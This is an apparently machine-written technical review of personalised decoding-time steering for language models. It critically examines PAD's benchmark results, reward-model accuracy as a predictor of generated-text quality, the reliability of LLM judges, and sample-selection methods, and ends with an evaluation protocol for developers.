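The experiments used prompts from P-Soups, adapted from an earlier evaluation called Koala, and the 1,000 validation prompts of HelpSteer2. The target qualities were helpful, harmless and humorous, all of which were in PAD's training data. A separate test covered unseen preferences such as "creative". A public reward model scored each quality, and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores many qualities at once, provided a second score for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 also compared each method's answers with those of the unsteered base model. The win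 rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the method's answer.

Most rival methods train the language model. MORLHF runs PPO on a weighted sum of rewards, and MODPO uses a multi-objective version of DPO. Personalized Soups and Rewarded Soups train one model per quality and merge their parameters, while MOD combines the predictions of such models. Rewards-in-Context also fine-tunes the model, while Aligner and MetaAligner rewrite the base model's answers. Preference prompting only adds the preference to the prompt.

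### GPT-4's verdicts

The table gives win rates on P-Soups for PAD and the closest competing methods. "One" means the system wrote a separate answer for each quality, and "three" means a single answer had to satisfy all three.

| Method | Qualities per answer | Helpful | Harmless | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | One | 74% | 92% | 88% | 84% |
| Preference prompting | One | 70% | 90% | 74% | 78% |
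| MetaAligner | One | 79% | 71% | 81% | 77% |
| Personalized Soups | Three | 72% | 92% | 80% | 81% |
| PAD | Three | 63% | 87% | 83% | 78% |
| Preference prompting | Three | 70% | 87% | 71% | 76% |
| MOD | Three | 60% | 84% | 78% | 74% |

PAD had the highest average, 84%, but on an easier task than Personalized Soups. Chen and colleagues weighted the three qualities equally in the trained methods, so each answer from Personalized Soups had to be helpful, harmless and funny at once. When PAD's answers also had to be all three at once, it scored 78%, three points below Personalized Soups.

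The results on HelpSteer2 are similar. With one quality per answer, PAD averaged 80% and preference prompting 75%. With three qualities, MetaAligner led with 72%, followed by PAD with 69% and Personalized Soups with 68%. GPT-4 preferred PAD's answers to the base model's for helpfulness only 43% of the time when there were three qualities, which means that steering made the answers less helpful.

Preference prompting is the most useful comparison because it requires little more than a change to the prompt. On P-Soups, with one quality per answer, PAD beat it by 4 points on helpfulness, 2 on harmlessness and 14 on humour. Only the humour gap is large, and a base model better at following instructions might have narrowed it. In one published sample, the prompted model was asked about self-sufficient living spaces and told to be "helpful, harmless, and humor". It replied that such a home needs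 "humor principles", including decorations that bring joy.

Small gaps could also be due to chance. The paper doesn't state how many answers GPT-4 compared, but in the test of other base models, all 12 win rates for individual qualities are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 comparisons each. With 50 comparisons, a win rate of 74% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

### Humour supplied most of the reward gain

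The public reward models show a much larger improvement than GPT-4 does. These are their average scores on P-Soups:

| | Helpful | Harmless | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.93 | 0.32 |
| PAD, one quality per answer | 1.31 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| PAD, three qualities per answer | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

With one quality per answer, humour rose by 2.43, helpfulness by 0.25 and harmlessness by 0.20. Humour therefore accounted for about five sixths of the gain in the average, which combines scores measured on three different scales. With three qualities per answer, helpfulness fell and harmlessness barely changed, so the whole gain came from humour.

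Even the humour figure is uncertain. In the paper's comparison of decoding strategies, greedy PAD scores 0.82 for humour instead of 1.50, although the settings appear to be the same and the scores for the other two qualities nearly match. Greedy decoding gives the same text on every run, so chance can't explain the difference. Using the scores from that comparison, the average would be 1.06.

The reward models that graded PAD probably also helped to train it. Chen and colleagues took these three public models from earlier work that included Rewards-in-Context, and they labelled most of PAD's training data with the Rewards-in-Context scoring procedure. If the same models did both jobs, PAD learned to produce what its graders score highly. Preference prompting lacked this advantage, but several of the trained baselines had it, because the researchers built them with the reward models from Rewards-in-Context.

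ArmoRM, a more independent check, showed little improvement. With one quality per answer on P-Soups, its helpfulness score rose from 0.63 to 0.67 and its harmlessness score fell from 0.97 to 0.93. It did not score humour.

The public reward model and GPT-4 also give conflicting results for the baselines. The reward model scores Personalized Soups at −0.72 for helpfulness, far below the base model's 1.06, yet GPT-4 preferred Personalized Soups' answers 72% of the time. MORLHF scores slightly above the base model for harmlessness, but GPT-4 preferred it in only 4% of cases. Chen and colleagues acknowledge such inconsistencies and conclude that the reward model can be unreliable.

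### Moving the reward model to other base models

Chen and colleagues then used the same reward model, without retraining, to steer four other base models:

| Base model | Helpful, before and after | Humour, before and after | Average GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.98 → 1.37 | −0.10 → 0.53 | 79% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on examples | 1.59 → 1.67 | −0.95 → 0.93 | 75% |
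| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.63 → 0.86 | 1.38 → 1.08 | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.06 → 1.38 | 1.59 → 1.97 | 85% |

On average, GPT-4 preferred the steered text in every case, which is good evidence that the reward model can work with more than one base model. Harmlessness raised these averages most, with win rates between 92% and 100%. The clear failure was humour on Llama 2, where the score fell from 1.38 to 1.08 and GPT-4 preferred the steered text only 56% of the time. Llama 2 Chat already scored well for humour, so a reward model trained on a different model's probabilities had less room to improve the text and was more likely to make it worse.

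In the published table, Llama 2's average reward also falls, from 0.97 to 0.96. But the labels on the two harmlessness columns look swapped, because the numbers under each label are in the other grader's range elsewhere in the paper. With the labels swapped back, the average rises from 0.99 to 1.03.

Llama 3 8B Instruct, the ordinary chat version, scored 1.59 for humour before any steering, more than the 1.50 that PAD achieved on its main base model. Much of PAD's gain on the base model may therefore be the kind of improvement that ordinary chat training already provides. Steering still raised the chat version's humour score, but by 0.38, compared with 2.43 for the base model.

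It is unclear how this test worked for three of the four models, because PAD's scoring rule requires the base model and the reward model to use the same tokens. Llama 3 Instruct shares the reward model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Llama 2 and Mistral each have 32,000 tokens and Gemma has about 256,000, and the same token number generally stands for different text in different vocabularies. The paper does not mention the problem or explain how the tokens were matched.

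The experiments almost certainly matched tokens between the two models in some way. If the program had looked up the reward for the same token number, the bonuses would have been close to random, and GPT-4 would hardly have preferred the results three times in four. One workable method is to turn each candidate into text, append it to the answer so far, and split the result again with the reward model's tokeniser. If "photovoltaic" is one token for the base model and three for the reward model, its reward is the sum of three log-ratios. This takes extra computation, because a single pass of the reward model no longer scores every candidate. Scoring only the first piece is faster, but then "photovoltaic" might get the same bonus as "photograph". The choice affects speed and quality, so anyone who wants to steer a model from another family should check which method the released code uses before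 relying on these results.

### What the judge rewarded

GPT-4's win rates are the strongest evidence for PAD, but they may not measure personalisation. The paper's sample grading prompt covers general qualities such as helpfulness and level of detail, but not humour or the user's preference. The researchers call this prompt a sample, so they may have used a different one for the humour test, but they print no other. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, and the researchers do not report swapping the order to check whether GPT-4 followed it.

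In one published sample, a simulated user asks what to do in Okinawa and wants a "preliminary, concise, and factual" answer. PAD and preference prompting both list five activities with a sentence or two on each, and PAD adds a thank-you at the start and good wishes at the end. GPT-4 rated the two answers equally concise and preferred PAD's, partly because it offered a "slightly richer and more detailed visitor experience", even though the user had asked for a concise, preliminary answer.

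In the other sample, PAD was supposed to give a helpful, harmless and humorous answer to the question about self-sufficient living spaces. Its answer recommends rainwater harvesting, solar panels, waste management and a garden, and contains no joke. GPT-4's comments praise the practical content and don't mention humour. On this evidence, PAD won by being more useful, which is an improvement but not the humour the user requested.

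PAD can be funny when humour is the only preference. Asked for an internship offer letter from Apple, it wrote a formal letter for "expert" and one with lines such as "AI for the win, baby!" for "humorous". The difference is obvious without a judge. But the letters are hundreds of words long, so they can't have come from the main tests, which stopped every answer at 128 tokens. That limit would have cut off both Okinawa answers partway through their lists.

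No real users took part, and reward models or GPT-4 did all the grading. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that personalised alignment still lacks reliable benchmarks. They also list slower generation as a limitation and leave the best use of the extra computation to future work.

### Later tests

No independent group appears to have repeated the P-Soups or HelpSteer2 experiments. The closest follow-up is *Persona-judge* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers. It reprints most of PAD's P-Soups baselines with nearly identical numbers but leaves out PAD.

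Their table includes ARGS, which steers with an ordinary reward model and is missing from PAD's results. ARGS and PAD both had a GPT-4 win rate of 74% for helpfulness, and for harmlessness ARGS had 94% and PAD had 92%. The figures come from different papers, but they provide no evidence that a personalised reward model improves on an ordinary one for these two qualities. This isn't very surprising, because nearly everyone wants helpful and harmless answers.

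Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that needs no reward model. The base model drafts tokens under one preference prompt, then accepts or rejects them under another, and the two prompts swap roles as the text grows. Its win rates were 84% and 98%, higher than PAD's on both qualities, though the paper's main comparison leaves out humour. These scores can be unstable. Changing the number of drafted tokens between one and six moved the average helpfulness reward between 0.90 and 1.29, with no clear trend. That range is wider than PAD's gain in helpfulness, although PAD's greedy decoding avoids the variation that comes from sampling.

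Other groups have used PAD as a baseline on the harder task of imitating a particular person's writing. Song and colleagues ran it with Qwen3-8B on two public benchmarks, LaMP and LongLaMP. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the generated text shares with what the person wrote, multiplied by 100. The retrieval method finds four of the user's past texts and puts them in the prompt.

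| Task | No personalisation | PAD | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 14.6 | 15.8 | 17.8 |
| Scholarly titles | 42.5 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| Tweet paraphrases | 49.7 | 50.2 | 50.6 |
| Abstracts | 33.1 | 35.5 | 38.2 |
| Topic writing | 24.7 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| Product reviews | 29.2 | 30.8 | 39.8 |

PAD scored higher than unpersonalised text but lower than retrieval on every task. The gap to retrieval was usually small, but it was 9 points on reviews. Retrieval has an advantage because it can copy a user's favourite words from their past texts. PAD was designed to follow stated preferences, so a weak score on imitation is little evidence of how well it does that.

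*SpecSteer* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result on three of these tasks. PAD scored 27.9 on reviews and 27.5 on topic writing, against 23.2 and 25.5 for keyword retrieval, but scored lower on abstracts, with 38.6 against 39.9. The retrieval baseline used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and retrieved texts lowered that model's score on reviews and topic writing. PAD's advantage may therefore be limited to models too small to make good use of examples in the prompt. An unpersonalised model with 32 billion parameters, given none of the user's writing, scored higher than PAD on all three tasks, with 31.2 on reviews, 29.5 on topic writing and 40.2 on abstracts.

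## Checking whether the generated text suits the user

Steering can go wrong at three points. The reward model may predict the user's preferences incorrectly. Its predictions may be correct but have too little effect once the system adds its scores to the base model's. Or the combined scores may rank finished answers correctly but still produce text the user would not choose. In a study posted in December 2025, Rezk and colleagues tested all three for several personalised reward models. Success on the first two tests barely predicted the quality of the generated text. With larger base models, examples in the prompt worked better than any of the reward models.

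### Three measures

Reward accuracy is the share of a user's held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one, so random guessing would get 50% on average. Held-out pairs are those the system did not use for training or for fitting the user's weights.

Policy accuracy is the same test applied to the combined decoding score. Suppose the base model's average log-probability per token is −1.5 for the chosen response and −1.2 for the rejected one, and their rewards are 0.4 and 0.2. The reward model ranks the pair correctly, but with a strength of 1 the combined scores are −1.1 and −1.0, which puts the rejected response first. With a strength of 2 they are −0.7 and −0.8, which puts the chosen response first. Rezk and colleagues compute policy accuracy for the base model alone, with a non-personal reward, and with a personalised one. Comparing the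 three shows whether guidance helps and whether personalising it helps further.

Both measures score existing text. When a system writes, it chooses among its own candidate tokens and may never produce anything close to either response in the pair. The last measure, behavioural alignment, is therefore the similarity between the generated text and what the user wrote for the same prompt. Rezk and colleagues measure it with the word-overlap score ROUGE-1, with ROUGE-L, which also accounts for word order, and with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings.

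Word overlap is a crude measure. If a researcher called a paper "Fast Decoding for Large Language Models", the title "Decoding Large Language Models Quickly" would get a ROUGE-1 score of 73 out of 100. "Speeding Up Text Generation in LLMs" would get zero, though it means much the same.

### Six methods on three datasets

| Dataset | Training users | New users | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR, summaries of Reddit posts | 10, with 2,097 comparisons each | 31, with 100 each | SmolLM2, up to 1.7B |
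| PRISM, conversations | 1,232, with 22.1 each | 139, with 14.5 each | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B |
| Pref-LaMP, titles of papers | 485, with 48.8 each | 126, with 49.2 each | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B |

The personalised methods were LoRe, PReF, VPL, PAL, P-DPO and MPU, a simple baseline that gives each user their own small network. LoRe and MPU each had two versions. The non-personal rewards were GenARM and two ordinary reward models, one of which averages a reward over all the tokens. The rewards steered the base model using the rule from *ARGS*, except for P-DPO, which tunes the language model, and PAL, which can't guide decoding. All the reward models had half a billion parameters or fewer.

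The other comparison methods put example texts in the prompt, a technique called in-context learning, and used no reward model. One version picked the examples at random, and the other retrieved relevant ones.

### Ranking pairs

On TLDR, LoRe was the only reward that helped:

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy, smallest base model | Policy accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | – | – |
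| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| MPU, averaged variant | 77.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Ordinary non-personal reward | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 46.7% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| Base model alone | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

LoRe beat the base model by 16 to 20 points at every size, and all the other rewards made the ranking worse. That is odd, because Rezk and colleagues tuned the strength of each reward to maximise policy accuracy on the training users, and a strength near zero would have matched the base model. Either the search left out very low strengths or the best settings for the training users did not suit the new users.

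Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree, as the share of pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Between reward accuracy and policy accuracy, it was 0.31 with the smallest base model and 0.08 to 0.09 with the larger ones. A tau of 0.08 means that the method with the higher reward accuracy also has the higher policy accuracy in 54% of pairs. However, only eight methods have both scores, so chance alone would make tau vary by about 0.29 if the two measures were unrelated. The true relationship could therefore be considerably stronger or absent.

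On PRISM, the non-personal reward had the highest reward accuracy, at 77.9%, followed by PReF at 74.3%. LoRe had 66.0%. With the two smaller base models, VPL had the highest policy accuracy, by at most 2 points, despite a reward accuracy of only 68.4%. Rezk and colleagues emphasise this result, but all these figures rest on one test pair for each of 139 users, so each has a standard error of about 4 points. On the full test set, the non-personal reward's accuracy falls to 64.5%, less than 2 points above PReF's.

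These results also cast doubt on the 71.0% that Bose and colleagues reported for LoRe on PRISM. Rezk and colleagues say the released code does not reproduce LoRe's lead over a non-personal reward, because of a fault in how it prepared the data. Their own version of LoRe's set-up scored 55.6%, almost the same as the released code.

### Writing titles for papers

TLDR and PRISM contain no text written by the users to compare with the output. Rezk and colleagues therefore built Pref-LaMP from LaMP-5, a public collection of researchers' abstracts and titles. For each abstract, the chosen response is the researcher's own title, and the rejected response is the title of a paper with a similar abstract by another researcher. They first used titles written by a language model as the rejected responses, but a simple classifier could recognise those by their machine-made style.

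The task is to write a title for a new abstract. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Ordinary non-personal reward | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| GenARM | 40.8 | 43.5 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| VPL | 31.0 | 35.2 | 36.0 | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
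| Retrieved examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

With the 7-billion-parameter model, retrieved examples added 3.4 points and the best personalised reward added 0.5. This 2.9-point lead falls to 1.7 points with the 3B model, and both leads are somewhat smaller than the "3–5 point" gain in the original abstract. With the two smaller models, several rewards beat retrieved examples by more than a point. A likely reason is that small models make poor use of long prompts, since random examples made both of them worse.

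Neither reward accuracy nor policy accuracy predicted these scores. The second non-personal reward, which averages over tokens, had the highest policy accuracy of any reward at 0.5B, 79.1%, but the titles generated with it scored only 31.4, far below the unsteered model's. Across methods, Kendall's tau with ROUGE-1 was between −0.11 and −0.15 for reward accuracy and between −0.02 and −0.16 for policy accuracy. These correlations are too weak to show that higher accuracy lowers the scores, but they give no reason to choose a reward model by its accuracy.

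At 7B, LoRe, the ordinary non-personal reward and the averaged variant of MPU got suspiciously similar scores (45.97, 45.96 and 45.92), although their reward accuracies were 66%, 85% and 67%. Rewards that disagree so often would not normally produce text of the same quality. Perhaps the tuned strengths were so low that the rewards rarely changed a word, and the half-point gain came from some other difference between the guided and ordinary decoding code. The tuning for this dataset partly favoured text with low perplexity (text to which a language model assigns high probability), which would encourage weak guidance. Running the guided code with a strength of zero would show whether the gain comes from the code rather than the rewards.

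### A reward model judging its own work

Rezk and colleagues also used each reward model to compare the text it had guided with the unsteered text. GenARM scored its guided text higher at least 99.8% of the time at every model size. Yet at 7B, its titles had a slightly lower ROUGE-1 than the unsteered ones (45.2 against 45.5) and a slightly higher BERTScore. The non-personalised reward model scored its guided text higher 99.9% of the time. VPL, whose guided text was much worse, did so about 50% of the time.

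A win rate is circular when the reward model that guided the generation also judges the result, because selecting for high scores favours errors that raise the score as well as real quality. Suppose ten answers are equally good, their scores differ only by random error, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. If the same reward model then compares that answer with an eleventh, equally good one, the kept answer will win ten times in eleven. Guided decoding repeats this kind of selection at every token, so the win rate can approach 100% without any improvement in the text.

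This may explain some of the earlier successes with guided decoding, as Rezk and colleagues suggest, but not all of them, because Khanov and colleagues and *GenARM* also reported comparisons by GPT-4. A milder form of the same problem arises when the grader also labelled the training data, as probably happened with PAD.

### How much the study proves

The study did not test PAD, whose reward model is 16 times as large as the one used for Pref-LaMP and produces a log-ratio for each token. Most of the reward models in the study were trained on whole responses but used to score fragments. GenARM avoids that mismatch and still did no better, which suggests that scoring fragments is not the only problem, although the study's version of GenARM was not personalised. P-DPO is closer to PAD, but the study used it as a tuned model rather than to guide another model. Its scores are identical in the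 tables for all four model sizes, so they are probably a single result repeated.

Decoding itself may be the cause of poor results. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports that ordinary controlled decoding with general rewards did not improve Llama 3 8B Instruct. One reward model made the text worse, and another had a negligible effect even with twice the training data. The failure is not universal, since Chen and colleagues improved the same base model with PAD, at least according to GPT-4.

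The titles are a bigger limitation. A title is a dozen words that mostly have to match the abstract, which leaves little room for taste. The rejected title also belongs to a different paper, so a reward model can often pick the right one by matching it to the abstract, without any information about the author. This probably explains why non-personal rewards reach 85% on Pref-LaMP while most personalised ones stay below 70%. Reward accuracy on this dataset is therefore a poor measure of how well a model captures a person's preferences, which makes its failure to predict personalised writing less surprising.

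It is unclear whether the retrieved examples helped because they were personal. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a system on LaMP-5 that compresses a researcher's history into eight vectors. The titles it generated had a ROUGE-1 of 50.08 with the right researcher's history and 50.06 with a random researcher's. The compression may have lost the personal details, and Romanova and colleagues do not conclude that the histories lacked them. Still, examples may help mainly by showing what a paper title looks like. Random examples gave more than half of the gain at 7B, and Rezk and colleagues report no test with examples from another author.

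Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) provide the most useful counterexample to Rezk and colleagues' negative result in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. They trained a small network to predict how much an answer would overlap with the text the user actually wrote, and used it to adjust uncertain tokens. The prompts already contained some of the user's history, so the study tested whether guidance adds anything to examples, which Rezk and colleagues did not test. On short texts and long answers, guidance was on average about as good as drawing two to four answers and using the network to pick the best, but on news headlines it did worse than a single ordinary sample.

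Ma, Zhang and Zhao defend word overlap by arguing that a person's style lies partly in their exact words, which measures of meaning don't capture. They also used BLEU, another overlap measure, to check the answers the network selected from 64 candidates, and the network still beat four general reward models on all nine datasets. They did not run this check on guided decoding, and they left a human study for future work.

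### Personalized RewardBench

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, test reward accuracy with longer answers. Their 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, a dataset that lists what the user wanted the answer to each question to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers those points and another that avoids them. Human annotators rated how well the answers met the user's needs, giving those that covered the points between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 and those that avoided them about 1.5.

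The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash itself. Given the list of points, the same model scored 98% to 99%, so the pairs are clear enough for anyone who knows what the user wants. But most models took the main test without any information about the user, so an accuracy of 70% to 75% means that they could choose the right answer in many pairs by general quality. The human ratings support this, because the rejected answers also scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness.

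Personalised reward models did worse than the best general ones. VPL scored 58% to 67% and PAL about 50%. The test is unfair to both methods because they normally learn from several choices by the same person, and the benchmark has only one question per user. For PAL, the researchers had to replace the fitted user weights with a network that estimates them from a profile.

Ma and colleagues give weak evidence for their claim that the benchmark faithfully predicts how well a reward model will improve generated text. They used six reward models to choose among 16 answers and to tune a language model with PPO. The rank correlation with benchmark accuracy was 0.26 for choosing and 0.37 for PPO. Both correlations are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with six models a correlation has to be about 0.8 or more to be distinguishable from chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark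 accuracy ranked second in both uses. Ma and colleagues did not test guided decoding. Their results fit Rezk and colleagues' finding that reward accuracy is a poor guide to the finished text.

### Who should judge the text

Comparing generated text with what a user wrote works for titles and emails, because people write these themselves. It doesn't work when users ask questions they can't answer, because they have no reference answer to compare with. Someone has to judge those responses, preferably the user, and using a language model as the judge instead creates new problems.

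Language models used as judges can mistake text that only sounds personalised for text that is. In *APM* (2026), researchers told a model to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. The personalisation score that a language model gave the text rose by 369%. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), human annotators and language models judged the same 100 scenarios. The humans spotted 94.4% of the answers that had ignored relevant facts about the user, while the best language model spotted 63.9%.

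In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, by Zhang, Liu and August (2026), human annotators rated 54.6% of personalised answers no better than generic ones, while every language model used as a judge gave higher ratings than the humans did. The best judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at about 0.37, and those of reward models trained on human ratings at about 0.3. Both figures are close to the annotators' correlation with one another, which was only 0.325. The annotators were also rating answers for other people, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the person being served should ideally be the judge. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), users of a research assistant did the judging themselves, and four language models were no better at predicting whether those users would be satisfied than a rule of always guessing the more common answer.

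A judge needs at least some information about the user the text is for. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), a language model without information about the user chose the unpersonalised answer in 62.5% of comparisons. Given the user's profile, it did so in 54.8%. Scrambling the profile removed only 57% of that drop, so some of the drop came from having any profile at all.

### A test protocol

Reward accuracy and policy accuracy are cheap, so a developer should measure them first, on users and prompts left out of training. A reward model that ranks a user's pairs no better than chance is unlikely to steer well for that user. Beyond that, the evidence gives no reason to prefer a system with 80% to one with 70%. The system then has to write answers to the same prompts in several ways:

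| Compare steering with | What a win shows |
|---|---|
| The same decoding code at a strength of zero | The reward improves the text |
| A non-personal reward, trained on the same comparisons without user labels | Personalising the reward helps |
| Retrieved examples, or the stated preference, in the prompt | Steering may be worth its extra cost |
| The weights of another, similar user | The weights fit this user in particular |

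The non-personal reward model needs to be trained separately, without user information. Hiding that information from a model trained with it overstates the benefit of personalisation, because the model has learned to rely on the information. In a news-sorting task, Romanova and colleagues found that a user's history raised accuracy by 4.8 points over the same model with the history hidden, but by only 2.3 points over a model trained without any history.

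The other user should be similar to the target user, for much the same reason. In that task, swapping in a random user's history lowered the score by 10.1 points, mostly because the topics no longer matched, while a similar user's history lowered it by 3.6. For people who were not in the training data, the advantage of using their own history over a similar user's was 0.65 points, which was not clearly different from zero. With steering, the developer should also scale the two preference vectors to the same length. Otherwise the swap may change the strength of the guidance as well as the preference.

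Users are the best judges of whether the text suits them. They should see the two answers in random order, without knowing which method produced each. In *Less Is Personal* (2026), human judges answer separate questions about faithfulness to the task, consistency with the user's style, and overall preference, so a fluent, correct answer doesn't win on style unless it also matches the user's. The judge must not be the reward model that did the steering, or a model that labelled its training data. If a language model has to do most of the judging, it should see the user's profile and judge each pair in both orders. The developer should then check a sample of its verdicts against the users' own.

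With 400 comparisons, a win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, and more if many come from the same few people. Results for one user are far less certain. If every user truly preferred the steered text 60% of the time and each judged ten pairs, about one in twenty would pick the unsteered text at least seven times. Romanova and colleagues found that a tenth of their users accounted for about half of the total effect of having the right history. But each user had only about five test items, and the effect looked almost as concentrated when they reassigned the results to users at random.

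A developer should therefore publish each user's result with the number of comparisons behind it, and check whether users differ by more than chance would produce. If there are too few comparisons to tell, averages for groups of users with similar preferences are more reliable. *P-GenRM* (2026) computes accuracy for each group and then averages the groups, so that small groups count as much as large ones. An average over all users can easily hide harm to a small group. For example, if steering raises satisfaction by 3 points for 90 users and lowers it by 20 for the other 10, the average still rises by 0.7.

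## When to use steering, and what limits to set

Steering makes the most sense when a developer can read the base model's token scores, serves many users, and wants to match preferences that are hard to put into words. Otherwise, a simpler method is usually better to try first.

| Method | Access to the base model | Needed from each user | Memory and speed | Control over strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
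| Preference or examples in the prompt | Text only | A description or a few past texts | One model, longer prompts | Coarse, through wording |
| Choosing among samples | Text only, if a separate model scores them | Depends on the scorer | Many answers per request | Number of samples |
| Steering without a reward model | Token scores at every step | A description | One set of weights, extra passes | Varies by method |
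| PAD | Token scores at every step | A description, or comparisons to fit the weights | Two or three sets of weights, about twice the time | Guidance strength |
| Private fine-tuning | The weights | Past texts or comparisons | A small adapter per user, normal speed | Mostly set in training |

Writing the user's preference into the prompt takes the fewest resources, so it should be the baseline for the other methods. Retrieving examples takes slightly more, and with a 7-billion-parameter model it beat every reward model that Rezk and colleagues tested. *EXACT* chooses the wording automatically from a user's past comparisons, and its extra steps take about 5% of the answering time. However, prompts give little control over how strongly a preference is applied. A developer can ask for a "concise" or a "very concise" answer but can't predict how much shorter the second will be.

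Private fine-tuning needs more data from each person, but it suits heavy users because a trained adapter adds almost no delay.

### Choosing among samples

Selection works only if the base model already writes some answers that suit the user and the system can recognise them. Ma, Zhang and Zhao tested both conditions on nine datasets: three of short texts such as headlines, three of long answers to questions, and three of explanations for recommending a product or place. They drew 64 answers per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had some of the user's history in its prompt, then found the answer that overlapped most with the target text by ROUGE-L.

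The best of the 64 samples was often much closer to the target than a single sample. Judging from the published gains, one sample scored about 19 out of 100 on the Amazon dataset, and the best of 64 scored about 30. General reward models, which had to choose without seeing the target, captured at most 23% of the available gain, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On long answers, their choices were no better than a single sample.

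Some of that gain was never achievable, because a candidate can share words with the target by chance, and no scorer can predict this without seeing the target. The "best" answer also depends on the measure. The top candidate by ROUGE-L was also the top candidate by BLEU for only 12% to 37% of prompts.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao's ranker is a small network, with 1 to 30 million parameters, that predicts an answer's overlap with the target. It reads the base model's hidden states, the internal vectors from which the model predicts its next token, at the end of the question, the user's history and the candidate answer. It chose better answers than all four general reward models on all nine datasets, with a score of about 26 on Amazon, and its size made little difference. An 8-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned for the task did better on every dataset, but the largest ranker achieved 45% to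 94% of that model's gain.

The ranker is also fast. On one A6000 GPU, generating 64 short texts took 0.65 seconds and ranking them took less than 0.1 milliseconds. The current code needs another 0.13 seconds to recompute the hidden states. Scoring with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took 2.4 seconds, though slower software explains part of the difference. For long answers, generating the candidates took about 11 seconds, so the ranker's speed matters much less.

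The ranker probably learned little about individual users. On the recommendation datasets, giving it another user's data changed the score by less than 0.1 points out of 100. Ma, Zhang and Zhao explain that the prompt has already personalised the candidates, so the ranker only has to judge which one is closest to the target. It could do this partly by learning the usual length and phrasing of the target texts. The targets for the long answers came from Personalized RewardBench, where Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, so high overlap with them doesn't show a match with the user's own writing.

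Steering a single answer with the ranker matched the best of two to four samples, but this is weaker evidence for steering than it seems. The steered runs used greedy decoding, while the samples were drawn randomly at a temperature of 1, which often gives less typical wording. Changing the guidance strength tenfold left the score on paper titles identical to four decimal places. The study reports no run with guidance switched off, so greedy decoding may account for most of the improvement.

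### Getting the preference signal from the base model

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, choose among samples without training a scorer. They compute the probability of each answer $y$ to a question $x$ twice, with and without the preference text $p$ in the prompt. Their score can be written as

$$S(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x,p)+(\kappa-1)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,p)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

The setting $\kappa$ controls how much the preference counts. At $\kappa=1$, the score is the ordinary log-probability with the preference in the prompt. Suppose one answer has a log-probability of −40 with the preference and −41 without it, while another has −42 and −46. At $\kappa=1$, the first answer scores higher, at −40 against −42. At $\kappa=20$, the researchers' usual setting, the scores are −21 and 34, so the second answer scores higher because the preference raised its probability more.

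This works like PAD's log-ratio, but uses a change of prompt instead of a tuned backbone. The theory behind it assumes that the model maximises one reward without the preference and another with it, and defines the preference reward as the difference between them. The decomposition is therefore true by definition, and only experiments can show whether the ratio measures what a user wants.

On PrefEval, which tests whether answers respect a preference stated earlier in the conversation, greedy decoding scored 67.0. Using REAR to choose from 16 samples raised the score to 74.1, compared with 69.0 when the base model scored its own samples through a yes-or-no question. A tree search guided by REAR reached 77.7 but took more than three times as long as choosing among samples. Raising $\kappa$ improved the fit to the preference but made answers less helpful.

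In the same experiments, greedy decoding scored 67.0 with no gap between the preference and the question, but 13.3 with about 1,000 tokens of other conversation between them. REAR raised the lower score only to 29.9. Repeating the preference next to the question is therefore worth trying before any of these methods.

Choosing from 16 samples with REAR took 14 times as long as greedy decoding, compared with 23.5 times with an external reward model. Linear Alignment and Amulet, two methods that steer tokens without a reward model, took 31 and 92 times as long, although they ran on different software. Linear Alignment also scored 64.2 on the stated-preference test, which was lower than greedy decoding.

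In *Persona-judge*, Zhang and colleagues have the base model draft tokens under one preference prompt and judge them under another. The model always keeps a token that is at least as probable under the judging prompt as under the drafting prompt. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to its judging probability divided by its drafting probability. It replaces a rejected token with one that is more probable under the judging prompt.

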